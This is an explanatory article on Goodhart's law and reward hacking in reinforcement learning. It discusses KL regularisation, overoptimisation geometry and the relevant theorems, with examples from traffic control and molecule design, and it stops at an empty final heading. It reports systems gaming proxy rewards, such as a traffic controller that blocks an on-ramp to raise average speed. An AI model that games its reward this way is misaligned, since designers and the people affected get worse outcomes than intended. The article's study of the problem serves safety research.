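# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning without regularisation: how badly optimised proxy metrics fail

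## What does it mean to optimise a naive metric without regularisation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, without being told which actions are right. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Researchers use the method to control robots and simulated traffic, and companies use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions.

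The designers of a reinforcement learning system have to express their goal, such as smooth traffic, as a quantity that a computer can calculate after every action. This quantity is usually only a proxy for the goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to diverge from the goal once it is optimised. How far it diverges depends on how hard the training optimises it and on whether there is any regularisation, which here means keeping the system near behaviour that people already know to be sensible.

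### A traffic controller whose reward is average speed

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studthe effects in a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A learning system drives the rest.

The state is the position and speed of every car at a given moment, though the system observes only its own cars and their immediate neighbours. The action is the acceleration it gives to each of its cars. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. After each action, the simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a reward. The training algorithm repeats this many times and adjusts the network to increase the return, the sum of all rewards with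 later ones counting for less.

The return can also be written using the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a. The return is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, up to a constant factor. Since the rewards R stay fixed, training can only shift frequency from some state-action pairs to others, and it may shift frequency towards pairs that nobody had in mind when writing R.

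*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a version of this simulation in which the designers want short journeys. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. The proxy reward, which the policy is trained to increase, is average speed. This is a reasonable choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive as people do, a correlation that the paper confirmed in the simulator. The policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp stood still and their commutes grew without limit.

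The speed readings in this example were correct throughout, and the code had no errors. Pan and colleagues class the failure as an ontological error, in which the proxy measures the right concept (congestion) using the wrong quantity. They also describe misweighting, where the proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, and errors of scope, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion into side streets. A proxy need not be a formula. For language models, it is often a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preference judgements to predict how good an answer is.

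Some rewards are too bad to count as naive metrics. If a designer rewarded long commutes, poor results would be unsurprising. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that an ordinary policy visits. This condition is mild because the two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations that ordinary driving rarely or never produces, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp.

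### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the demand for money in Britain followed a fairly stable pattern, and the Bank used his work to argue for dropping direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the pattern broke down for the Bank's preferred measure of money. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that similar patterns failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",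 comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

Both wordings cover several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise, and the goal turns out lower than the score suggested.
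- Extremal: extreme values of the metric occur in unusual circumstances, where the relationship that held in ordinary ones may no longer hold.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher changes the marks instead of teaching.
- Adversarial: somebody else with different goals exploits the metric, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

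These mechanisms differ in how much harm they can do. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of it, a higher score still means a better result on average, but the gain is smaller than it looked. The other mechanisms can turn a gain into a loss. The blocked ramp looks like a mixture of extremal and causal failure, extremal because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, and causal because the policy raised speed in a way that does nothing for journey times.

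### The distance from a reference policy

If the problem is unusual behaviour, one remedy is to penalise the system for departing from a reference policy that its designers know behaves sensibly. The reference policy can be a model of human driving in the case of traffic, and for a language model it is normally the same model before reinforcement learning.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single decision it is

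KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy and the sum runs over all actions a. In words, take the logarithm of how many times more often the trained policy chooses an action than the reference does, and average over the trained policy's own choices. The unit is the nat. A policy that always takes an action which the reference takes 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reference takes the action once in a million times, the figure is 13.8 nats. An action ten thousand times rarer thus costs only three times as much. An action that the reference never takes costs infinitely much.

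The penalised objective subtracts this distance from the reward. In the form that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse, training maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r] is the expected reward and β sets the price of each nat. The best policy under this objective has an exact form: the probability of an action is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β). The reference supplies a starting probability and the reward multiplies it up or down. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory of the 2000s and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. It holds for any reward. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), learned preference rewards and verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a matching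 answer, enter the same formula in the same place.

To see what β does, suppose a car on the ramp can either merge or stop. The reference policy merges 99% of the time, and the proxy reward is 1 for merging and 2 for stopping.

| β | How often the optimal policy stops | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

At β = 1 the policy is still close to human driving, but by β = 0.1 it has almost completely departed from it. Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The penalty for stopping every time is 4.6β, and once that is small compared with the one extra point of proxy reward, the reference has almost no influence.

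As β goes to zero, the problem becomes ordinary reward maximisation, although *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that the maximisation is still only over actions that the reference gives nonzero probability. This restriction is weak when the reference is a neural network, because neural networks typically give nearly every action some probability.

Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, the optimal language model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few texts that tie for the top. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so it is a separate loss from the one that Goodhart's law describes. With a flawed reward, the two combine because the policy concentrates on whichever output the proxy overrates most.

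### Three things called regularisation

Papers on reinforcement learning use "regularisation" for at least three techniques, and only the KL penalty just described keeps a policy close to sensible behaviour.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices. It is meant to encourage exploration, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preventing the policy from settling too early on a single action. Mathematically, it is the special case of the KL penalty in which the reference gives every action the same probability. But random actions produce neither sensible driving nor sensible text. In the ramp example, the policy stops 73% of the time with an entropy bonus at β = 1, compared with 2.7% with a human-like reference at the same β.

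The other device limits the size of each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares the new policy with the one from just before the update. It stops rewarding changes once an action's probability has moved beyond a set band, commonly about 20%. This keeps training stable but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates. If an action's probability rises by 20% at every update, it goes from 1% to near certainty in 26 updates, and from one in a million in 76, and most training runs are much longer than that.

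Clipping removes the incentive to move further outside the band, but it does not cap the probability ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the probabilities of unsampled actions can also drift. The same paper describes a variant of PPO with a KL penalty measured from the previous policy, so a reader who finds "KL penalty" in the description of a system has to check which policy the penalty is measured from.

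Pan and colleagues trained their traffic controllers with PPO, but the larger controllers still stopped their cars on the ramp. "Without regularisation" therefore means without an anchor, even if the training algorithm includes other forms of regularisation.

### Yardsticks for "how badly"

A policy can fail in the sense that it ends up worse than it was at its best during training. Often the true reward rises for a while and then falls as the proxy reward keeps climbing, a stage known as overoptimisation. The policy may still be better than it was at the start, and stopping earlier would have avoided the decline, provided that somebody could identify the peak.

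Falling below the reference policy is worse than a mediocre result, since the designers would have done better not to train at all. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for this case. In their traffic experiment, with rewards given in thousands, the human-driving reference scored −2.28. A policy trained directly on the true reward, which is impossible in practice but useful as a ceiling, scored −0.93. The policy trained on average speed without regularisation scored −57.38, the median of five runs. Training could have gained at most about 1.35 over the reference, but training on average speed lost about 55, some forty times as much.

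The harshest comparison is with not deploying the system at all. For the traffic controller, this is the same as comparing it with the reference, because people would drive the cars without it. For other systems, the two comparisons differ. A language model that produces nonsense is far below its reference, but users can see the nonsense and stop reading, so the harm beyond a wasted investment may be small. A controller that doses insulin badly can leave a patient worse off than having no controller. Training determines how far a policy falls below its reference, but the harm relative to having no system also depends on what people use the policy for and how easily they can switch it off.

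### Why the domain might matter

The controller could block the ramp because it could set any acceleration, including one that brought a car to a halt. A controller limited to two merging speeds could not have done this. With more actions available, it is more likely that one of them scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward, and a search that maximises the proxy will favour that action. But more actions also mean more good ones, so it is not obvious that a large action space makes the outcome worse on balance.

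Designers can repair a metric when they know how it will fail. A fine for stationary cars would have dealt with the parked ones, but it might have produced cars that creep along the ramp at walking pace. Regularising towards human driving discourages both behaviours without designers having to predict them, because both are rare among human drivers. It should therefore be most valuable where gaming is hard to anticipate. Testing does not always reveal the problem in advance either. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the smaller networks merged normally, and the behaviour switched abruptly to blocking as the networks grew.

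The true result can also take longer to measure than the proxy. Average speed is available every second, but commute time is known only when the journey ends. A car stuck on the ramp never completes its journey, so a log of completed journeys would leave it out and might show an improvement. Pan and colleagues give the example of video recommendation, where engineers want to improve users' well-being but measure clicks and watch-time because well-being is hard to measure. The longer the true result takes to arrive, the more the system trains on the proxy alone, and the more people it affects before anyone notices a problem.

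## Why does more optimisation help at first and then hurt?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain overoptimisation, in which the true reward rises and then falls. Training pushes a policy in one direction until it reaches the limit of what any policy can do. The policy then has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

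### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The explanation depends on the occupancy measure, which assigns a frequency to each pair of state and action. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| coordinates, but its rules tie some of them together, so only |S| × (|A| − 1) can vary independently.

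Policies cannot reach every point in this space. No frequency can be negative, for example, and a policy can visit a state only as often as the environment allows. These constraints are all linear, so the attainable points form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A policy that acts at random lies in the interior.

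The return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function defines a direction in this space, and the return grows at a constant rate as the point moves in that direction. The proxy reward and the true reward are two such directions. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between them after removing the part of each reward that no policy can influence. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

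Training moves the point in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this is the direction of the proxy itself, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point hits a face, where some action's frequency is zero and can't fall further. It then slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward may keep rising, but it can fall if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face.

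The point usually hits many faces before it reaches the proxy's maximum. After each turn, it gains no more proxy reward per unit of distance than before, and usually less. Late in training, it moves almost perpendicular to the direction in which proxy reward increases fastest, so even a small disagreement between the two rewards can make the true reward fall. The risk of such a fall therefore grows with optimisation pressure. This argument assumes that training follows the steepest path exactly, which practical algorithms do only roughly.

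### An example with two decisions

Suppose a traffic controller faces two situations equally often, whatever it does. On the highway it can keep its speed or brake, and on the ramp it can stop or merge. Let x be the fraction of the time it keeps its speed on the highway, and y the fraction of the time it stops on the ramp. Each possible policy is then a point in a square, with x and y each running from 0 to 1.

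The proxy, average speed, gives 3 points for keeping speed and 1 point for stopping on the ramp, because a stopped car leaves the highway clear. The proxy return is therefore 3x + y. The designers also give 3 points for keeping speed, but they subtract 1 point for stopping, so the true return is 3x − y. The cosine of the angle between (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 8/10, so the angle is about 37 degrees.

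| | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Training reaches the edge | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

At first the controller learns both to keep its speed and to stop on the ramp, and keeping its speed helps the true return more than stopping hurts it. Once it always keeps its speed, it can raise the proxy further only by stopping more often, so the true return falls.

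The final policy here is still better than a random one, but that isn't always the case. With a proxy of 2x + y and a true return of 2x − 3y, the angle is 83 degrees. The true return starts at −0.5, rises to −0.25 at the edge and ends at −1. An angle below 90 degrees guarantees that the true return improves at the start of training, but does not determine where it ends.

### How often does the true reward fall?

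Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random. One served as the true reward, and they mixed in increasing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy at a range of optimisation pressures, using a planning method with full knowledge of the environment.

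The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. Proxies at a wider angle to the true reward produced larger drops and earlier peaks. The effect was weaker for agents that gave little weight to future rewards, and the number of states made no detectable difference. Drops were very slightly smaller when more actions were available.

The paper compares drops across environments using the normalised drop height. This rescales the true return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracts the value at full pressure from the highest value at any pressure. In the traffic example, the worst policy scores −1 and the best scores 3, so the rescaled return falls from 0.83 to 0.75, a drop of 0.08. Most drops in the experiments were small. In the follow-up tests on random environments, the fitted average drops were about 0.03 or less.

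These figures need careful reading because "less optimisation" in the paper means behaviour closer to random. Karwowski and colleagues vary the pressure mainly with an entropy bonus, and use another rule as a check. Both make choices more random as the pressure falls, until at zero the policy picks every action with equal probability. None of the experiments compares full optimisation with a reference policy that behaves sensibly.

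Whether training helps or hurts overall can depend on the policy it starts from. In the traffic example, a human-like driver who keeps speed and merges 99% of the time has a true return of 2.96. The fully trained controller has a true return of 2.0, which is twice that of a random policy but about a third lower than the human-like driver's. If training started from the human-like policy, the true return would rise only to 2.99 before falling to 2.0, so nearly all of the training would do harm. The 19.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often unregularised training ends below a sensible reference policy, and that frequency could be much higher.

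### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is currently moving at an angle α to the proxy, then the true reward is at most α + θ away from the direction of movement. It cannot fall while this sum is 90 degrees or less. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

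(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

In the traffic example, sin 37° is 0.6 and the proxy vector has length √10, or 3.16, so the threshold is their product, 1.9. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance inside the square but only 1 along the edge, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training at the edge, where the true return peaks.

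Before the stopping point, the return cannot have fallen under any reward within θ of the proxy. The policy at the stopping point also has the best worst-case return over those rewards of any policy on the training path. The second result depends on gains diminishing along the steepest path, but the first does not.

Both claims depend on a correct upper bound on θ, which cannot be worked out from the proxy alone. A designer in the traffic example who believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees would use a threshold of 0.82 and train all the way to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the amount of data used to learn a reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They acknowledge that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

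The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it stops as soon as any reward within the bound would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The average loss from stopping early ranged from about 10% of the true reward in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. In the random environments, the median loss was close to zero, but some runs lost almost all of their reward.

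The paper recommends the method for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than performance. It also sketches a less wasteful version in which, whenever the rule would stop training, designers collect more information about the true reward and continue with a better proxy and a smaller bound. Both versions require the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

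### Does the angle measure the right thing?

Readers who discussed the paper online objected to its use of the angle between two rewards as a measure of distance. If a proxy is within some small error of the true reward everywhere, the policy that maximises it can lose at most twice that error, whereas the familiar disasters happen when a proxy works in ordinary circumstances and fails completely in unusual ones. The angle does not capture this difference because it gives no extra weight to the states and actions that sensible policies actually produce. Another critic pointed out that two randomly drawn rewards in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, and that real designers do not draw rewards at random. The experiments blend the two rewards to cover a range of angles, but the 19.3% figure still depends on how the paper generated them.

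A change to the traffic example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose the penalty for each stopped car is 30 points instead of 1, because the car blocks everyone behind it. The human-like driver stops only 1% of the time, and the proxy and true rewards still have a correlation of 0.58 over that driver's behaviour. This satisfies the condition of Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure correlation under a base policy because the weighting matters. But the angle between the two rewards is 103 degrees, and training on the proxy lowers the true return from the first step, taking it from the driver's 2.67 to −27.

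One author accepted much of the objection, agreeing that many cases of Goodhart's law involve rewards that look close under one kind of behaviour but are far apart by the paper's measure. The author replied that the equal weighting follows from the mathematics and captures whether two rewards agree in general. On this view, the results are mainly useful for training schemes that can keep re-estimating the angle. This is a reasonable defence of the geometry, but designers still have no way to tell from ordinary behaviour whether their proxy is safe.

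Even a small angle between the proxy and the true reward can lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards a terminal goal with a large reward. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state far from either. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by waiting there forever. Because the agent can collect the large reward only rarely, the polytope is thin in the direction of the true reward, and a slight change in the reward's direction moves the optimum to a distant corner.

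### When the learner confuses a signal with a cause

The planning method in those experiments knew the effects of every action, so the reward was the only possible source of error. A system that learns by trial and error can go wrong even when the reward is perfect. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a dog in Scotland that wants to wear its coat in the rain and leave it off in the sun. The dog can see a barometer, which usually predicts the weather for the next period. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to high but doesn't affect the weather.

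Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each on this problem. When the dog could not observe the air pressure directly, DQN always learned to press the button on a low reading and then go out without a coat, which earned an average reward of 2.05. A2C always learned to wait for a high reading without touching the button, and averaged 4.15.

DQN learns from a store of past experience, and the dog's observations did not record whether a high reading came from the weather or from the button. Ashton suggests that DQN therefore associated the button with the good results of real high pressure. A2C learns only from its current policy, which may be why it avoided this mistake. This explanation is a hypothesis from one toy problem, and Ashton notes that giving the learner its previous actions might fix the failure. But it is a clear case of the causal variant of Goodhart's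 law, and a better reward would not have prevented it.

### Why almost every proxy can go wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is nearly impossible to avoid these difficulties by finding a simpler proxy that never conflicts with the true reward. It defines two rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable pairs are trivial ones, in which the rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

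Unless two rewards point in exactly the same direction, some move raises one and lowers the other, and a policy in the interior of the polytope can make that move. In the original traffic example, raising y by four units for every unit of x adds 7 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return.

The result changes if the system can choose from only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values these at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is safe, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

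But the impossibility holds for any set of policies that has some volume, including the set of nearly optimal policies. By the same reasoning, it holds for the policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference that gives every action some probability. Regularisation towards a reference can therefore limit how far the policy moves in a harmful direction, but it cannot remove the conflict between a proxy and the true reward.

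The theorem shows what is possible, but not how likely it is or how large the effect would be. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never encounter them, and even if their true rewards differ negligibly.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses the size of the loss for one common kind of proxy, which includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In the paper's model, all the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the system eventually has to take resources from the omitted attributes to keep raising the ones in the proxy.

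One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation drives revenue and engagement to 7.07 and the other two to zero, which lowers utility to 14.1, below where it started. Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement had been neglected, but the proxy keeps rising past the balance point, so the system has no reason to stop there.

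The loss here is modest because the neglected attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain assumptions. Utility must increase with every attribute, and the system must pursue the proxy to its limit. Changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens, for instance, if each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources than the last. The final utility then ends up below any level chosen in advance, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

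The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumption about how far an attribute can fall. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem as roughly saying that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily poorly if the space contains an arbitrarily poor area. The meta-review recorded doubts about how well the result applies to current real-world settings. The theorem still indicates the direction of the error, since the system uses up whatever the proxy omits, but the amount of damage depends on what is omitted and how far it can fall.

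Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. First, if the system leaves the unmentioned attributes untouched, a suitable proxy matches the true utility, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. Second, people can update the proxy as the world changes, so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

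## Does a larger space of actions make the failure worse?

A larger action space adds both good actions and bad ones that score well, so its effect depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Karwowski and colleagues found no extra harm from more actions, but their proxies were randomly mixed, so there was no reason to expect especially large errors on particular actions. Real proxies are often accurate in some places and badly wrong in others, in which case the size of the space can matter much more.

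### Picking the best-looking candidate

Suppose every candidate action has a true value V and a proxy score of V + X, where X is an error unrelated to V. V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A search picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. On average, half of the winner's score is true value and half is error.

The last column of the table changes one assumption. One candidate in 1,000 now has a glitch, meaning an error of at least 10, and glitches become four times rarer each time their size doubles.

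| Candidates compared | Winner's proxy score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.01 |

With normal error, a larger space still helps, because the true value keeps rising even though the proxy overstates it by a growing amount. Selecting on V directly would reach 4.9 with a million candidates, so selecting on the noisy proxy loses about 29% of the possible gain. This share is the same at every n.

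With glitches, the winner's true value rises at first as the number of candidates grows, then falls almost to zero, the average of all candidates. Among a million candidates, about 1,000 have glitches. The winner is the one with the largest glitch, usually an error of several hundred, so its true value is close to that of a candidate drawn at random.

The difference comes from how quickly extreme values become rare. Fewer than 1% of draws from a normal distribution that fall beyond four standard deviations also fall beyond five. If the true value and the error are both normal, a score of 8 most likely comes from about 4 of each, which is some nine million times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 8. Large glitches become rare much more slowly. A glitch above 104 is only 8% rarer than one above 100, whereas a true value near 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than one near 0. Another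 four points of score are therefore much more likely to come from a slightly larger glitch than from a higher true value.

Kwa and Thomas (2023) give the general result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* It applies when value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition), and the value's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it returns to the average of all candidates. If the error's upper tail is instead lighter than exponential, the expected true value rises without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not remove the problem with heavy-tailed error.

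In this work, "catastrophic" means only that strong selection ends up no better than no selection. It cannot end up worse as long as value and error are independent.

### When value is heavy-tailed or the error depends on it

True value can be heavy-tailed too, for instance if a few research ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. An extreme score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If the two distributions are identical, about half of the top scores are real successes and half are flukes, so the search is still worthwhile on average. But Kwa and Thomas give an example in which errors are only twice as large as values at the same percentile, and the expected value still goes to zero in the limit. If value has the clearly heavier tail, the share of flukes falls to zero instead.

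The independence assumption is the weaker part of the model. One critic of the post objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but they would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial faces, and this error is not random noise. Kwa and Thomas also call independence a strong assumption. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, which would make both value and error more variable.

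If a proxy's error depends on the true value, picking the highest-scoring candidate can do worse than chance even when the error has light tails. Suppose half of the candidates have a true value of +1 and half have −1. The proxy is right on average for both groups, but its error has a standard deviation of 1 for the good candidates and 3 for the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the best good one scores about 4 and the best bad one about 8, so picking the highest score almost always selects a bad candidate, while a random choice would select a good one half the time.

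The model also treats optimisation as picking the highest-scoring candidate from a list, whereas reinforcement learning changes a policy step by step and may never reach that candidate. For such a system, n is the number of candidates that training can effectively compare, so a larger space makes no difference if training cannot explore it.

### Molecules that satisfy the score

Drug design has one of the largest action spaces in practical use. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues put the number of molecules chemists could feasibly make at 10^60 to 10^100 in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their system writes a molecule one character at a time in SMILES, a notation in which C stands for a carbon atom and digits mark where rings open and close. They first trained a network, which they call the prior, to imitate 1.5 million known structures from the ChEMBL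 database. The prior serves as the reference policy.

The test task was to generate molecules without sulphur. The reward was 1 for a valid string without sulphur, 0 for an invalid string and −1 for a string with sulphur. One version of the model was trained on this reward alone. The other was anchored to the prior. It learned to match a target log-probability for each string, equal to the string's log-probability under the prior plus a multiple of its reward. Up to a constant, these targets are the log-probabilities of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Both versions started from the prior and trained for 1,000 steps.

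| | Prior | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 |
| Average number of rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 |
| Average number of aromatic rings | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Average cLogP | 3.4 | 3.4 | 11.3 |

The unanchored version learned to generate mostly long carbon chains, with none of the structure that makes the prior's molecules look like drugs. The last row gives the logarithm of how many times more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. That ratio was about 100 million times higher for the unanchored version's molecules than for the prior's.

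The unanchored version gained almost nothing on the proxy in return. Both versions avoided sulphur 98% of the time, and the carbon chains were better only in being valid three percentage points more often, probably because a plain chain has no rings or brackets to leave unclosed. A policy that excluded invalid strings and molecules containing sulphur, and kept the relative probabilities of everything else, would have earned the maximum reward at a KL divergence of about half a nat from the prior. This good solution was therefore very close to the starting point, but the reward did not favour it over the carbon chains.

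A third version added the prior's log-probability to the reward. This is a KL penalty without the part that rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out, so the best policy is to repeat whichever string has the highest combined score. This version produced small, simple molecules with an average weight of 232, and only 92% were free of sulphur.

The anchored method found real successes in an enormous space when given a more realistic goal than avoiding sulphur. Olivecrona and colleagues used it to raise the score of a model that predicts whether a molecule acts on the dopamine receptor DRD2. The share of predicted actives rose from 3% to 97%, though this figure comes from the proxy and proves little by itself. The system also became roughly 250 times more likely to generate molecules from a test set of experimentally confirmed actives, none of which the predictor had seen in training.

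Starting from realistic molecules doesn't always prevent gaming. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator called Saturn that was trained on ChEMBL and then optimised only a docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. Within 10,000 evaluations, Saturn roughly matched the best scores that other methods had reached with 400,000. Its best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, and they did poorly on a standard measure of drug-likeness. This was a single run, intended to show how easily a search can exploit docking scores.

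*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) still uses the anchored design. Its open-source design tool, REINVENT4, adds the prior's log-probability to the score in the training target to keep molecules chemically plausible.

### Is the search or the predictor at fault?

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs that searches exploit quirks of a particular predictor. For each of three drug targets, the researchers split the data in half and trained three similar activity predictors. The first guided the search. The second was trained on the same half of the data with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. If the search were finding truly active molecules, all three scores should have risen together. Instead, the guiding predictor's score climbed while the other two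 lagged well behind and sometimes fell.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reran the experiment and proposed a different cause. They set aside some real molecules and found that the predictors already disagreed about them, most of all about those the guiding predictor scored highest. For the target EGFR, molecules with guiding scores of 0.5 to 0.6 scored below 0.2 with the predictor trained on the other half of the data. The control scores during the search were no lower than expected from this disagreement. The three datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, and one had just 40 active molecules.

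When Langevin and colleagues chose data and settings on which the predictors agreed, and started the search from similar molecules, the gap mostly disappeared. They acknowledge that this does not rule out exploitation in the original experiment. In the selection model, the search picks candidates partly for their error under both explanations. The explanations differ on whether that error is unusually large outside the original data or already present within it.

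More importantly, the molecules remained poor even when the predictors agreed. One of the search methods produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* summarises the work by Renz and colleagues and reports that the high-scoring molecules in that study included reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds and chains that nobody could feasibly make. A second predictor cannot detect such faults if it learned the same narrow property from similar molecules.

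Designers can add the missing requirement to the metric, but only after somebody has noticed that it is missing. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) describes adding a rough score for ease of synthesis, which increased the share of top candidates that chemists could make.

### Go, where the metric is exact

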